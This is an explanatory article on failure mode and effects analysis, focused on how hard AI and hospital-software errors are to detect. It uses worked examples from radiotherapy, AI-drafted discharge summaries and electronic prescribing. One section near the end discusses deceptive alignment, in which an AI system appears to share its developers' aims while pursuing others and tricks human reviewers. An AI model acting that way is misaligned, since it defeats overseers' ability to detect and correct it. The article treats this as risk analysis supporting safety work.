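# Ranking AI failure modes by how hard they are to detect

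## Detection ratings and the errors that remain

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could go wrong, called failure modes, and deciding which to deal with first. For each failure mode, a team writes down the likely cause, the effect, and how someone would notice it. In most current versions, the team also gives three scores, for how bad the effect is, how often the failure happens, and how likely it is to slip past the checks.

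That last score matters particularly for artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model can return garbled text, which nobody will mistake for an answer, or a fluent paragraph with one wrong figure in it. Developers have found ways to reduce the garbled text, just as designers of hospital software and computer memory found ways to reduce obvious errors. But the wrong figures may stay as frequent as before, and some of these measures may even produce more of them.

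### The worksheet and its three scores

The US military wrote the first procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), MIL-P-1629, in November 1949 to work out what equipment failures would do to a mission and the people on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *FMEA/FMECA* describes the method's spread to NASA's Apollo program in the 1960s and later to the car industry. Ford brought it to car making amid controversy over the safety of its Pinto, according to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019), and hospitals have since adapted it.

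*Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) explains the basic FMEA terms with the Takata airbag. The failure mode was an explosion of the inflator, the metal device that produces gas to fill the bag. The cause was an unsuitable chemical that reacted explosively after long exposure to heat. The effect was metal shards flying at the person in the seat. Manufacturers recalled 67 million airbags, and 26 people reportedly died. Nobody had predicted the failure at the design stage, which is when an FMEA is supposed to happen.

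The military's revised procedure, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), sets out a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. The analyst fills in the item and its function, the failure mode and its causes, the phase of the mission, and the effects on the part, the assembly above it and the whole system. Other columns list the method of detection, any backup or operator action that would limit the damage, and a severity category. The categories run from I, where the failure may cause death or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship, to IV, where it means an unscheduled repair.

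In the detection column, the analyst names the warning light, sensor or other sign that would alert the operator to the failure, or enters "none". The analyst normally treats each row's failure as the only one in the system. If a failure is undetectable, however, the analyst must also ask what second failure could combine with it to cause a catastrophe. The 1980 procedure ranked failures by severity and probability alone, with no number for detection, and it did not apply to software.

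The UK Ministry of Defence guidance includes an example row for a ship's ballast system. If something blocks a sea chest (a seawater intake in the hull), the ballast tanks do not fill and the ship loses stability. The detection entry lists the valve position indicators, the tank level sensors and, "if severe", how far the ship is leaning. The analysts gave a partial blockage a milder overall rating because the crew can detect it and the ship has three other sea chests.

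Later versions turn the detection column into a score. *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a quick-reference guide for car designers, gives scales from 1 to 10 for all three quantities. Severity (S) starts at "no discernible effect" and ends at a failure that makes the vehicle unsafe without warning. Occurrence (O) starts at one failure or fewer per 100,000 vehicles and ends at 100 or more per thousand. The detection rating (D) is 1 if the existing controls will almost certainly detect the failure, and 10 if they cannot detect it or if there are no controls. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

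RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams usually address the highest-scoring failures first. Renu notes the drawback that a rare but deadly failure can rank below a frequent nuisance. A high detection rating (D) means that the failure is hard to detect, which is easy to get backwards. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, a guideline on testing radiotherapy machines, used the clearer name "lack of detectability".

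The car designers' guide also has a sample row in which the failure mode is an inadequate FMEA. It scores 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, so the RPN is 100. The remedy is to bring in an expert facilitator, which lowers occurrence to 2 and the RPN to 40. The other two scores don't change. This is the usual pattern, because the guide recommends removing the failure or making it rarer and treats better detection as the last option. Most safety work therefore changes how many errors there are, and the team has to find out separately whether it also changes what kind of errors they are and how many of them people catch.

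### Every rating needs a named check

A detection rating depends on both the failure and the check, meaning any person, program or procedure that could notice the error before it does harm. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a Deloitte Australia report for the government, apparently written in part with AI, that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated quotation from a court. A reader cannot tell from the text of such a report that a court case is invented, because the case has a plausible name and a citation in the right format. But anyone who searches for the name in a legal database will find out within a minute that there is no such case. The failure therefore deserves a 9 or a 10 if the check is a reader, and a 1 or a 2 if it is a database lookup.

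Kalavagunta, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?*, compared two weekly programs for testing a radiotherapy machine's multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that shape the beam. If a leaf is out of place, the machine delivers too much or too little radiation. The first program is the commonly recommended "picket fence" test, in which the leaves form a row of stripes on an image and the physicist looks for a stripe out of line. The second adds four more tests. For a leaf out of position in a fixed beam, occurrence was 7 and severity 6 under both programs. D was 4 with the picket fence alone and 2 with the full set, which gives RPNs of 168 and 84. The team's threshold for corrective action was 125, so the fault exceeded it only when the picket fence was used alone. For another fault, which both programs check with essentially the same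 test, D was 2 in both.

These D scores are based on judgment. Experts gave the monthly tests a 4, and the team subtracted 2 points for tests done four to five times as often. The study's counts are more reliable. In seven years and 16,855 tests on 11 machines, the full program found 143 failures, and the picket fence pattern accounted for 9 of them.

Adding a check can also change how failures rank while the system itself stays the same. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, ran an FMEA on software that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer. In their top-ranked failure, the software picks the wrong isocenter, the reference point for aiming the beams, because stray objects in the scan look like the markers on the patient's skin. It scored 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detection,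 an RPN of 504. The team then added a guided manual check and a second algorithm that finds the markers by a different method and flags the plan if the two algorithms disagree. The detection score fell to 5 and the RPN to 315, although the planning software made the mistake as often as before. None of the added checks could address the physician approving a plan without reviewing it properly, so that failure kept its RPN of 300 and moved up from fourth place to second.

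Teams assume different checks when they score detection (D). *Failure mode effect and criticality analysis of ultrasound device by classification tracking* gives low scores to faults that are visible to the eye or obvious to the operator, middle scores to those an engineer can find with professional tools, and 9 or 10 to those that known methods are insufficient to detect. In *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, D depends on the control mechanisms already in place. *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams* scores every failure as if there were no safety check for it. One example is a slow drift in the magnet that steers the beam, which is hard to notice without monitoring but would presumably score much lower with the monitor running. A D of 8 from one of these papers, given without its assumptions, therefore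 cannot be compared with an 8 from another.

The description should also cover timing. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway*, a hospital team counted a failure as detected only if someone could identify it before it caused harm or before the specimen reached the next step. On the human-robot scale, a failure that people often discover only after a near miss already scores 7.

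### Loud and quiet failures

A loud failure comes with its own signal, such as an error message, a crash or an unreadable output. In a quiet failure, the output has the expected form and nothing about it signals that it is wrong. Computer scientists have long had a similar pair of terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard taxonomy in the field, divides failures by detectability into "signaled" and "unsignaled".

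Loudness is a feature of the output, but detection also depends on who is looking. An error message is a loud failure, yet it goes undetected if nobody opens the log file, while a quick lookup will catch the invented court case even though it is quiet. Quiet failures are usually harder to catch, though, because somebody has to decide to check an output that looks fine.

A safety measure aimed at loud failures can change what remains in several ways. One is selective removal, where the measure removes loud failures but leaves the number of quiet ones unchanged, so the quiet ones become a larger share of the total. For example, a spelling checker removes the misspelled words from a letter but leaves correctly spelled wrong words, such as "form" where the writer meant "from". Those wrong words now make up most of the errors in the letter.

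Now suppose the program corrects words automatically and sometimes guesses wrong. A misspelling that any reader would have spotted, and probably understood, becomes a correctly spelled word with a different meaning. This is called conversion, in which the measure increases the number of quiet failures by turning some loud failures into quiet ones.

Or the program may work perfectly, and the writer stops proofreading because no red underlining appears. The program adds no new errors to the letter, but nobody catches the old ones. In reduced checking, people or programs catch a smaller fraction of errors because errors have become rare or trust has grown. Kisling and colleagues warned of this when they wrote that automated planning can add risk through "the lack of active participation by a human user" who might have caught what the algorithms miss. The best evidence for reduced checking comes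 from pilots and other people who supervise reliable machines.

The effects can occur together, and an FMEA worksheet may not reveal them. Conversion moves errors from one row to another, so a team that rescores only the row it was working on will see only the improvement. In a session on FMEA at the *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), Yorke, Houston and colleagues made the general point that teams need to re-evaluate a remedy after putting it in place, and that experience may reveal new failure modes.

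### Counting undetected errors

To tell these effects apart one needs a count of the errors that get through. For each failure mode, let n be the number of errors and d the fraction that the checks catch. The number of undetected errors is then

U = sum over failure modes of n × (1 − d)

A failure that is hard to detect has a high D but a low d. Safety engineers use the same expression for hardware, where diagnostic coverage (DC) is the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry gives the rate of undetected dangerous failures as the rate of all dangerous failures times (1 − DC).

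Converting a D score into a value of d requires a table, and the steps are uneven. In the table Kalavagunta and colleagues used, a D of 4 means that 1% of failures go undetected, a 6 means 5%, an 8 means 15% and a 10 means 25%. Doubling the score from 4 to 8 means fifteen times as many missed errors, which is one reason to use the fractions when they are available.

In an example with invented numbers, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a loud error and 10 a quiet one. Reviewers catch 95% of the loud errors and 40% of the quiet ones. They miss 5 loud errors and 6 quiet ones, so U is 11, or 10% of all errors. The developers then introduce a change that removes 90 of the 100 loud errors. The table gives the starting point and three possible outcomes.

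| Per 1,000 outputs (invented figures) | Loud errors | Quiet errors | Caught, loud / quiet | Undetected (U) | Undetected share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 100 | 10 | 95% / 40% | 11 | 10% |
| Selective removal: 90 loud errors disappear | 10 | 10 | 95% / 40% | 6.5 | 32.5% |
| Conversion: 20 of the 90 become quiet | 10 | 30 | 95% / 40% | 18.5 | 46% |
| Reduced checking: 90 disappear, reviewers catch less | 10 | 10 | 60% / 20% | 12 | 60% |

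Selective removal cuts the total number of errors from 110 to 20 and the number of undetected errors by two fifths, so anyone who uses the outputs is better off. The undetected share nevertheless more than triples, because nearly all of the removed errors were ones the reviewers would have caught anyway. A statement such as "a third of the remaining errors are now invisible" can therefore be true even when the outputs have improved, and readers also need the number of undetected errors to tell whether they have.

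The share does matter to people who judge a system by the errors they find. Before the measure, the reviewers caught 99 errors and missed 11, or nine caught for every one missed. Afterwards, they caught 13.5 and missed 6.5. A manager who still applied the old ratio would conclude from the 13.5 caught that about 1.5 were missed.

With reduced checking, the number of errors that get past the reviewers, U, rises from 11 to 12, even though the measure removes 90 of the 110 errors and creates none. If the reviewers had caught 30% of the quiet errors instead of 20%, U would have stayed at 11.

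### How much conversion is too much

Conversion has a break-even point. Suppose a measure eliminates R loud errors as such, but a fraction f of them come back as quiet ones. The measure saves R × (1 − d_loud) undetected loud errors and adds f × R × (1 − d_quiet) undetected quiet ones. The two are equal when

f = (1 − d_loud) / (1 − d_quiet)

In the example this is 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8%. If more than 7.5 of the 90 errors become quiet, the measure lets through more errors than it stops. The formula assumes that converted errors are as hard to catch as the existing quiet ones and that reviewers do not become less careful.

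R cancels out, so the break-even fraction depends on how good the checks already were, not on the size of the measure. If reviewers had been catching 99% of the loud errors, the break-even fraction would be below 2%, because removing errors they nearly always caught would gain little. If they caught quiet errors as reliably as loud ones, it would be 100%, and conversion could do no harm by this count. A measure that is safe where checks on loud errors are poor can therefore do more harm than good where those checks are excellent.

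All this requires knowing n and d, which is difficult because the errors of interest are those that nobody found. In *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) show how to estimate both when staff carry out the same check twice. If the check catches a fraction c of the errors each time, the second round finds that fraction of the errors left by the first. The ratio of the second catch to the first is then 1 − c. In their radiotherapy clinic, the first round of 2,358 chart checks found 8 dose calculation errors and the second found 2. The ratio is a quarter, so c is 75%. Eight errors at 75% imply about 11 errors in all, one of which both rounds missed. The clinic was missing about 6% of these errors, compared with the 2% suggested by published expert consensus. With only ten errors found, Kim and colleagues did not consider that difference inconsistent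 with the consensus, but they did think the errors were more common in their clinic than the experts had assumed.

The method requires both rounds to be equally thorough and all the errors to be of a single kind. In the invented example, before the measure, the first round finds 99 errors and the second about 7 when loud and quiet errors are counted together. The resulting estimate is a catch rate of 93%, with about half an error left over. Nearly 4 errors actually remain, almost all of them quiet. The estimate is too low because the many easy catches make the check look better at finding difficult errors than it is. Counting each kind separately avoids the problem, at least if the second reviewer does not overlook the same errors as the first.

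### When some errors do more harm than others

U weights all undetected errors equally. Multiplying each term by a severity s accounts for unequal harm and makes the sum n × (1 − d) × s over all failure modes. The break-even fraction is then the expression above times s_loud / s_quiet.

Differences in harm can reverse the conclusion in either direction. Suppose an undetected quiet error does five times as much harm as an undetected loud one. The limit on conversion in the example then drops from 8% to under 2%. If 2 of the 90 errors turn quiet, the number of undetected errors still falls from 11 to 7.7, but the harm rises from 35 units to 36.5. Now suppose the loud errors are three times as harmful as the quiet ones, as they might be if a crash stops a machine that someone depends on. Then even converting 20 errors, which looked bad in the table, slightly reduces the harm, from 21 units to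 19.5. Only selective removal needs no such calculation, because it removes errors without adding any.

Severity is hard to separate from detection in practice. The car designers' scale gives a hazardous failure a 9 if it comes with warning and a 10 if it comes without, so the severity score already includes some of the penalty for being hidden. Ratings also depend on which errors a team records. Staff at Kim and colleagues' clinic logged every mistake in the outlines drawn around organs on a scan, including a missing slice too far from the beam to affect the patient. These errors were common and often missed, so occurrence and detection both came out at 10, against consensus values of 5 and 6, even though many of the errors did not matter.

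For AI systems, the average severity may also be misleading. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They describe the severity of failures by AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and some are catastrophic. The expected harm then depends largely on a few rare cases, and a review of several hundred ordinary outputs may not contain any of them.

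## Rating AI-written hospital summaries for detectability

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over their care, listing the diagnoses, the treatment and the medicines to take at home. A language model can write one from the patient's records, and it will usually read well whether or not it is accurate. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which reviewers checked 356 notes that AI had drafted from consultations. They found something missing in 18% of the notes, something invented in 11.5%, and an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if uncorrected in 5.3%.

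Until recently, few researchers asked which of these errors would hurt patients. Of the studies covered by the review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, only six (20%) analysed the models' failures, and just one of them examined the risks to patients.

### The Geneva scoring exercise

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted form of FMEA to AI-written hospital summaries. Eight experts from several disciplines listed failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and rewrote the occurrence, severity and detectability scores as five-point scales. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, then wrote 36 discharge summaries for four patients from real records at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. The final framework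 has 14 failure modes.

Agreement between reviewers improved from the first round to the second. It reached "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying the failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers also found the method easy to use, giving it 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted usability questionnaire.

Good agreement on detectability is encouraging because detection scores are usually guesses, but it does not make the scores accurate. Reviewers can only score the errors they find, so an error they all miss gets no score, even though it is the most likely to deserve the highest. When reviewers do find an error, such as a wrong dose, they were already looking for mistakes and have to imagine whether a busy doctor would have noticed it. A direct test would be to plant known errors in summaries and count how many of them doctors miss in ordinary work. The test would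 also need more than four patients, since summaries of the same records are likely to repeat the same difficulties.

Severity scores depend just as much on where raters set the threshold. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five older language models. In this stress test, 45 of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as an invented bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained at least one unsupported element, but only 65 contained something that could have changed a patient's treatment. Across the models, the first rate ranged from 73% to 100% and the second from 10% to 16%.

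Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity tiers themselves and put untraceable citations in the lowest, because these hinder verification without changing the advice. That rating is fair for severity, but a reader who cannot trace a citation also loses a way to check the claim attached to it, so any error in that claim becomes harder to detect. An FMEA worksheet scores each row separately and has no column for how one error affects the detection of another.

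### Two teams, two lists

The Geneva reviewers worked on the same texts with the same list of failure modes. Hospital teams that start from a blank worksheet agree far less. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports an experiment in which two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's risk priority numbers (RPNs) totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures.

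*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), by the same researchers, compared the worksheets from that experiment with the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents from three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. Omissions may be easy to overlook both when imagining failures and when checking for them, since there is nothing on the page to notice. Omissions were also more common than inventions in the 356 AI-drafted notes.

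The teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Shebl and colleagues treat this difference as evidence against the teams' scores. But an incident database contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so a failure that is hard to detect will look rare in it even if it is common. The comparison therefore tests the list of failure modes better than it tests the occurrence scores.

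In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, language models produced 79 failure modes that earlier analyses of automated radiotherapy planning, including the analysis by Kisling and colleagues, had missed. Three of the 79 had risk priority numbers above the high-risk threshold of 125, and all three concerned unclear responsibility between staff.

### Where the detection scale stops

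A detection score is easier to check if each value stands for a probability. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses such a scale for a generic hospital workflow in which a model marks tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on treatment. A detection rating (D) of 1 means a failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going undetected, and a rating of 10 means the chance is more than 1 in 5.

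The paper's hard-to-notice failure is a lack of robustness, where small variations in the image can lead to a wrong output. The paper shows how easily this can happen: a change to a scan that a person would hardly see made a model trained to outline the liver do clearly worse. The more obvious failure occurs when someone feeds the model an image of a kind it was not built for, and the output looks wrong.

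| Cause of the faulty output | Occurrence | Severity | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Input is outside the model's range | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The first RPN is eight times the second, and detection contributes more to the difference than severity or occurrence. Mercolli and colleagues warn that the numbers are illustrative. They also left existing checks out of the first round of scoring, so the score of 10 applies to a hospital where no specialist reviews the scan before treatment. They would lower it in a second round, because a patient is harmed only if the model is wrong and the physicians fail to notice. They advise against relying on physicians alone and suggest that clinics also test the model regularly on their own images, including corrupted ones.

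The scale cannot rank failures that often go undetected. Nine of its ten values cover failures that are missed up to 20% of the time, and anything missed more often scores 10. A failure missed 25% of the time therefore gets the same score as one missed 95% of the time. In the invented example of reduced checking, reviewers went from missing 60% of the quiet errors to missing 80%. With the same number of quiet errors, a third more would go undetected, but D would stay at 10 and the RPN would not change.

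This matters less for a machine whose alarms and inspections catch nearly everything, because the useful differences are then between low miss rates, such as one in a hundred and one in a thousand. For a reader checking fluent text, most of the useful differences could be between miss rates above 20%. A team could add values at the top of the scale or write down the estimated percentage.

### Signals and words instead of scores

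Pan and colleagues don't use the numbers. Their summary table for AI systems, which they call AI-FMEA, lists 12 failure modes, each with its typical causes, the signals that could reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. For unsupported statements, the signals are missing citations and contradictions with the source, and the controls include checks on where a claim came from. For a failing software tool, the signals are longer runs and a jump in tool errors.

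This resembles the 1980 military worksheet, where the analyst named the warning sign and gave it no score. Engineers can see what to build, but not how often the signal will appear when the failure does, and for some rows that may be seldom. For example, an invented court case can come with a citation, so a check for missing citations wouldn't catch it. The signal for overconfidence is "high-confidence errors", which only someone who already knows the right answers can see. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring missed high-severity actions, false alarms and the time to detection once a system is in use, which could supply the missing numbers.

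Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use words instead of numerical scores to rate deceptive alignment as an example. In this failure, an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They give the cause as training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, and the effect as harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate severity "catastrophic", occurrence "low but non-zero" and detection "extremely low". That detection rating would be a D of 10 on the usual scale. They conclude that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies heavy investment in studying and preventing the failure.

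The usual formula would not give deceptive alignment an extreme score. With 10 for severity, 10 for detection and 2 for occurrence, the RPN is 200, which is lower than the 240 for the unreliable tumour-marking model. With 1 for occurrence, it is 100, below the threshold of 125 in the radiotherapy studies. The case for giving deceptive alignment priority rests on how bad it would be, which the multiplication obscures.

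The detection rating is also low "by definition", because deception that everyone could see would not be deception. That is reasonable if the check is a person reading the system's outputs. But in the same table, Touzet and colleagues list other barriers against losing control of an AI system, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. If either can reveal deception, the rating for that check should be better, and only an experiment can show by how much.

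### Objections to multiplying the scores

The oldest complaint about the RPN is that it multiplies ordinal scores. Severity, occurrence and detection scores rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), called the method "seriously flawed" for treating such ranks as quantities. Wheeler, in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), called the product of three ordinal values "nonsense squared".

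Three scores from 1 to 10 can be combined in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products, because no product can have a prime factor larger than 7. The products bunch at the low end. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 different combinations. Wheeler describes two car faults that each score 360 and affect about one vehicle in three. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning, although engineers have a fairly good chance of finding it before production. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that they cannot detect at the design stage.

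Small disagreements can also have large effects. In Shebl and colleagues' example, a failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, so the RPN is 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64. If severity is 8 and occurrence is 3, the RPN is again 192, but the same rise adds only 24.

Defenders of FMEA have several answers. One reader who replied to Wheeler first sorts failures into three severity classes and uses RPNs only within each class. Another reader argued that the scores matter less than the thinking that comes before them, and Shebl and colleagues agree that FMEA helps a team understand its own process. The older car industry method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

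In the most useful reply, a reader proposed replacing the ranks with a cost in dollars, a probability of occurrence and a probability of non-detection. These can legitimately be multiplied to give the expected cost of undetected failures, which is the same calculation as weighting undetected errors by severity. The objection therefore applies to the ranks and no longer holds when a team has real frequencies and catch rates. The reader admitted that exact figures are much harder to get in practice than in theory.

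### Giving detection less weight

Some critics would drop detection from the ranking. According to PTC's *Risk Levels*, a help page for FMEA software, Paul Palady argued that detection is reactive, whereas severity and occurrence are proactive, so teams should rank failures by those two alone. He recommended plotting them on a chart divided into regions of high, medium and low risk. His argument has merit, because better inspection leaves the faulty design in place and the next inspector may be less careful. But his chart puts two equally frequent and equally harmful failures at the same point, even if checks catch one nearly every time and the other hardly ever.

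Wheeler keeps detection as a tie-breaker. He scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and writes the digits in that order as a three-digit code. A failure coded 431 then ranks above one coded 425, although checks almost always catch the first failure and almost never catch the second.

The car industry chose something in between. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA, the German car industry association, published a joint handbook that replaced RPN with a table of Action Priority (AP) ratings, as AIAG (2019) announced. The team looks up its three scores in the table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. Gray (2019), in the presentation *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explained that severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced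 the method.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, shows how the table changes which failures need action. A failure that could kill someone but that the checks almost always catch (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) has an RPN of 120, and so does a barely noticeable failure that the checks cannot catch (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). But the first has a high AP, so the team must act or document why the existing measures are enough, while the second has a low AP and requires neither.

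That settles the complaint about trivial defects outranking deadly ones, but it makes hidden failures less prominent. For a failure with severity 9 and occurrence 3, the table gives the same priority to every D from 7 to 10. At a severity of 7 or 8 with an occurrence of 1, the AP is low whatever the detection score, so a serious but very rare failure that nobody could detect requires no action. Barsalou notes that AP ranks the urgency of actions and does not measure risk. A team worried about hidden failures would need a second list, sorted by the number of errors that get through.

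### Conversion into another row

A better formula would not help a team that rescores the wrong rows. Suppose a hospital's language model sometimes leaves the medication list in a discharge summary blank. Doctors nearly always notice this and fill in the list. Less often, the model completes the list but gets one dose wrong, and doctors miss this 60% of the time. The hospital adds a program that finds blank lists and tells the model to try again. Of every 40 blank lists, the model then fills in 26 correctly, fills in 10 with a wrong dose, and leaves 4 blank.

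The worksheet below uses invented scores and counts, with an arrow from the value before the change to the value after it.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | D | RPN | Errors per 1,000 summaries | Undetected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list is blank | 6 | 9 → 6 | 4 | 216 → 144 | 40 → 4 | 0.4 → 0.04 |
| List is complete, one dose is wrong | 8 | 7 → 8 | 10 | 560 → 640 | 10 → 20 | 6 → 12 |

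The team was working on blank lists, so it rescores the first row, sees the RPN fall by a third and closes the item. Every number it entered is correct, and total errors have fallen from 50 to 24. But the number of errors that doctors miss has nearly doubled, from 6.4 to about 12, and that increase appears only in the second row.

Rescoring both rows would reveal the problem, but only as a 1% rise in the sum of the two RPNs, from 776 before the change to 784 after it. The rise is small because the occurrence score goes up by only one point when wrong doses double, and the detection score (D) was already at its maximum.

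Because doctors were already catching 99% of the blank lists, the break-even point here is less than one converted list, and there were ten.

According to the VDA's summary, teams following the 2019 handbook should confirm that their actions worked, and Gray notes that the worksheet keeps the original scores for comparison. For blank lists, the natural check is to count how many remain, which would show a 90% drop but would not detect the wrong doses. To find those, the team would have to check the lists that the program had caused the model to fill in against the patients' records. This would work even if the worksheet had no row for wrong doses, just as the antibiotic teams had no row for omitted doses.

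## Electronic prescribing in hospitals

The hospital with the blank medication lists was a made-up example, but real hospitals made a similar change when they replaced paper drug charts with computers. Some handwritten orders are illegible and others lack a dose, so a pharmacist has to call the doctor. With electronic prescribing, the doctor picks the drug from a menu and the program prints a complete, readable order. If the doctor clicks on the wrong drug, the order is still complete and readable, so the pharmacist has no obvious reason to call.

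### Two Sydney hospitals before and after

Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, measured error rates before and after two teaching hospitals in Sydney introduced electronic prescribing. One hospital installed Cerner Millennium on a geriatric ward and kept three other wards on paper as controls. The other installed MedChart on a psychiatry ward and a cardiology ward, without controls. Pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the medication charts every day for at least two months before and after the change (one month on the psychiatry ward).

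The researchers counted an order as a procedural error if it was unclear or incomplete, or if it broke the formal rules for prescriptions. Clinical errors included the wrong drug, dose or route. They also labelled an error "system-related" if the software's design had contributed to it and another cause, such as the prescriber not knowing the drug, was unlikely.

Total errors fell by between 58% and 66% on the three electronic wards. On the control wards they fell by 11% to 20%, which could have been due to chance. The table combines the three electronic wards and uses rounded rates calculated from the study's counts.

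| Errors per 100 admissions | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 303 | 25 |
| Clinical, system-related | none | 56 |
| Clinical, other causes | 102 | 83 |
| All errors | 406 | 164 |

The whole improvement came from a fall in procedural errors. Clinical errors rose from 102 to 139 per 100 admissions, although the rise was statistically significant on only one of the three wards. The software contributed to 358 of the 1,029 errors that remained, or 35%.

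### Removal and conversion in the same figures

Procedural errors are mostly easy to detect and clinical errors mostly hard to detect, so the table shows roughly what happened to each kind. Clinical errors rose from a quarter of the total to 85%, mostly because the systems selectively removed procedural errors. If the systems had removed those and left the 102 clinical errors alone, clinical errors would still have made up 80% of the remainder.

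Clinical errors from other causes fell by about a fifth, but the 56 system-related ones more than offset this drop. The number of quiet errors therefore rose, as it does in conversion. The study compared rates rather than following individual orders, so it can't show whether the new errors replaced illegible orders or orders that the doctor would have written correctly by hand. The number of undetected errors is the same in either case.

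The effect varied with the type of error. The rate of wrong doses hardly changed at either hospital. But at the MedChart hospital, orders for the wrong strength of tablet or capsule rose from 6 per 100 admissions to about 24, and nearly all of the later ones were system-related.

Serious errors fell by 44%, from 25 to 14 per 100 admissions. An error counted as serious if it was likely to cause at least a longer stay, surgery or some permanent loss of function. About two thirds of the fall came from procedural errors, which can be dangerous because somebody may guess at an unclear order. Serious clinical errors also fell, from 17 to 13, but that could have been chance. Only 11 of the 358 system-related errors were serious, so the conversion in Sydney seems to have produced many minor errors and few serious ones. Other hospitals may have done worse. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors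 among multi-professional prescribers* cites case studies in which high-severity errors increased.

### How a menu produces a wrong order

For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed staff at a 750-bed American teaching hospital and surveyed 261 of its junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the ordering software could contribute to a medication error.

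Doctors could open the wrong patient's record. The prescribing program listed patients alphabetically, in small type and close together, and some screens did not show the patient's name. Of the doctors surveyed, 55% had had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for in the previous three months, and 23% had this trouble at least a few times a week. A doctor could also enter orders at a terminal where a colleague was still logged in, and so prescribe for the colleague's patient.

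Doctors could also easily choose the wrong medicine, because they might need 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking. Even when they chose the right medicine, they could order the wrong dose. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked it in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the usual or minimum dose. Nearly three quarters of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose for a drug they seldom prescribed.

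These percentages describe risky situations that doctors remembered, not errors, and the study did not compare the software with paper. Pharmacists at the hospital also reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. The software had old-fashioned, mostly single-colour screens. The director of the US health research agency that funded the work said the findings were typical of products early in their implementation (AHRQ, 2005).

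The two newer systems in Sydney had similar problems, though. *The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) analysed the errors on the same wards in more detail. It counted 493 system-related errors instead of 358, and the difference equals the number of timing errors in the new count. In 43% of the 493, the doctor had picked the wrong item from a menu. One doctor wanted to prescribe 1 ml of nystatin drops, an antifungal, by mouth four times a day, but chose the cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and then edited the order. The final order was for 10 ml of cream every four days.

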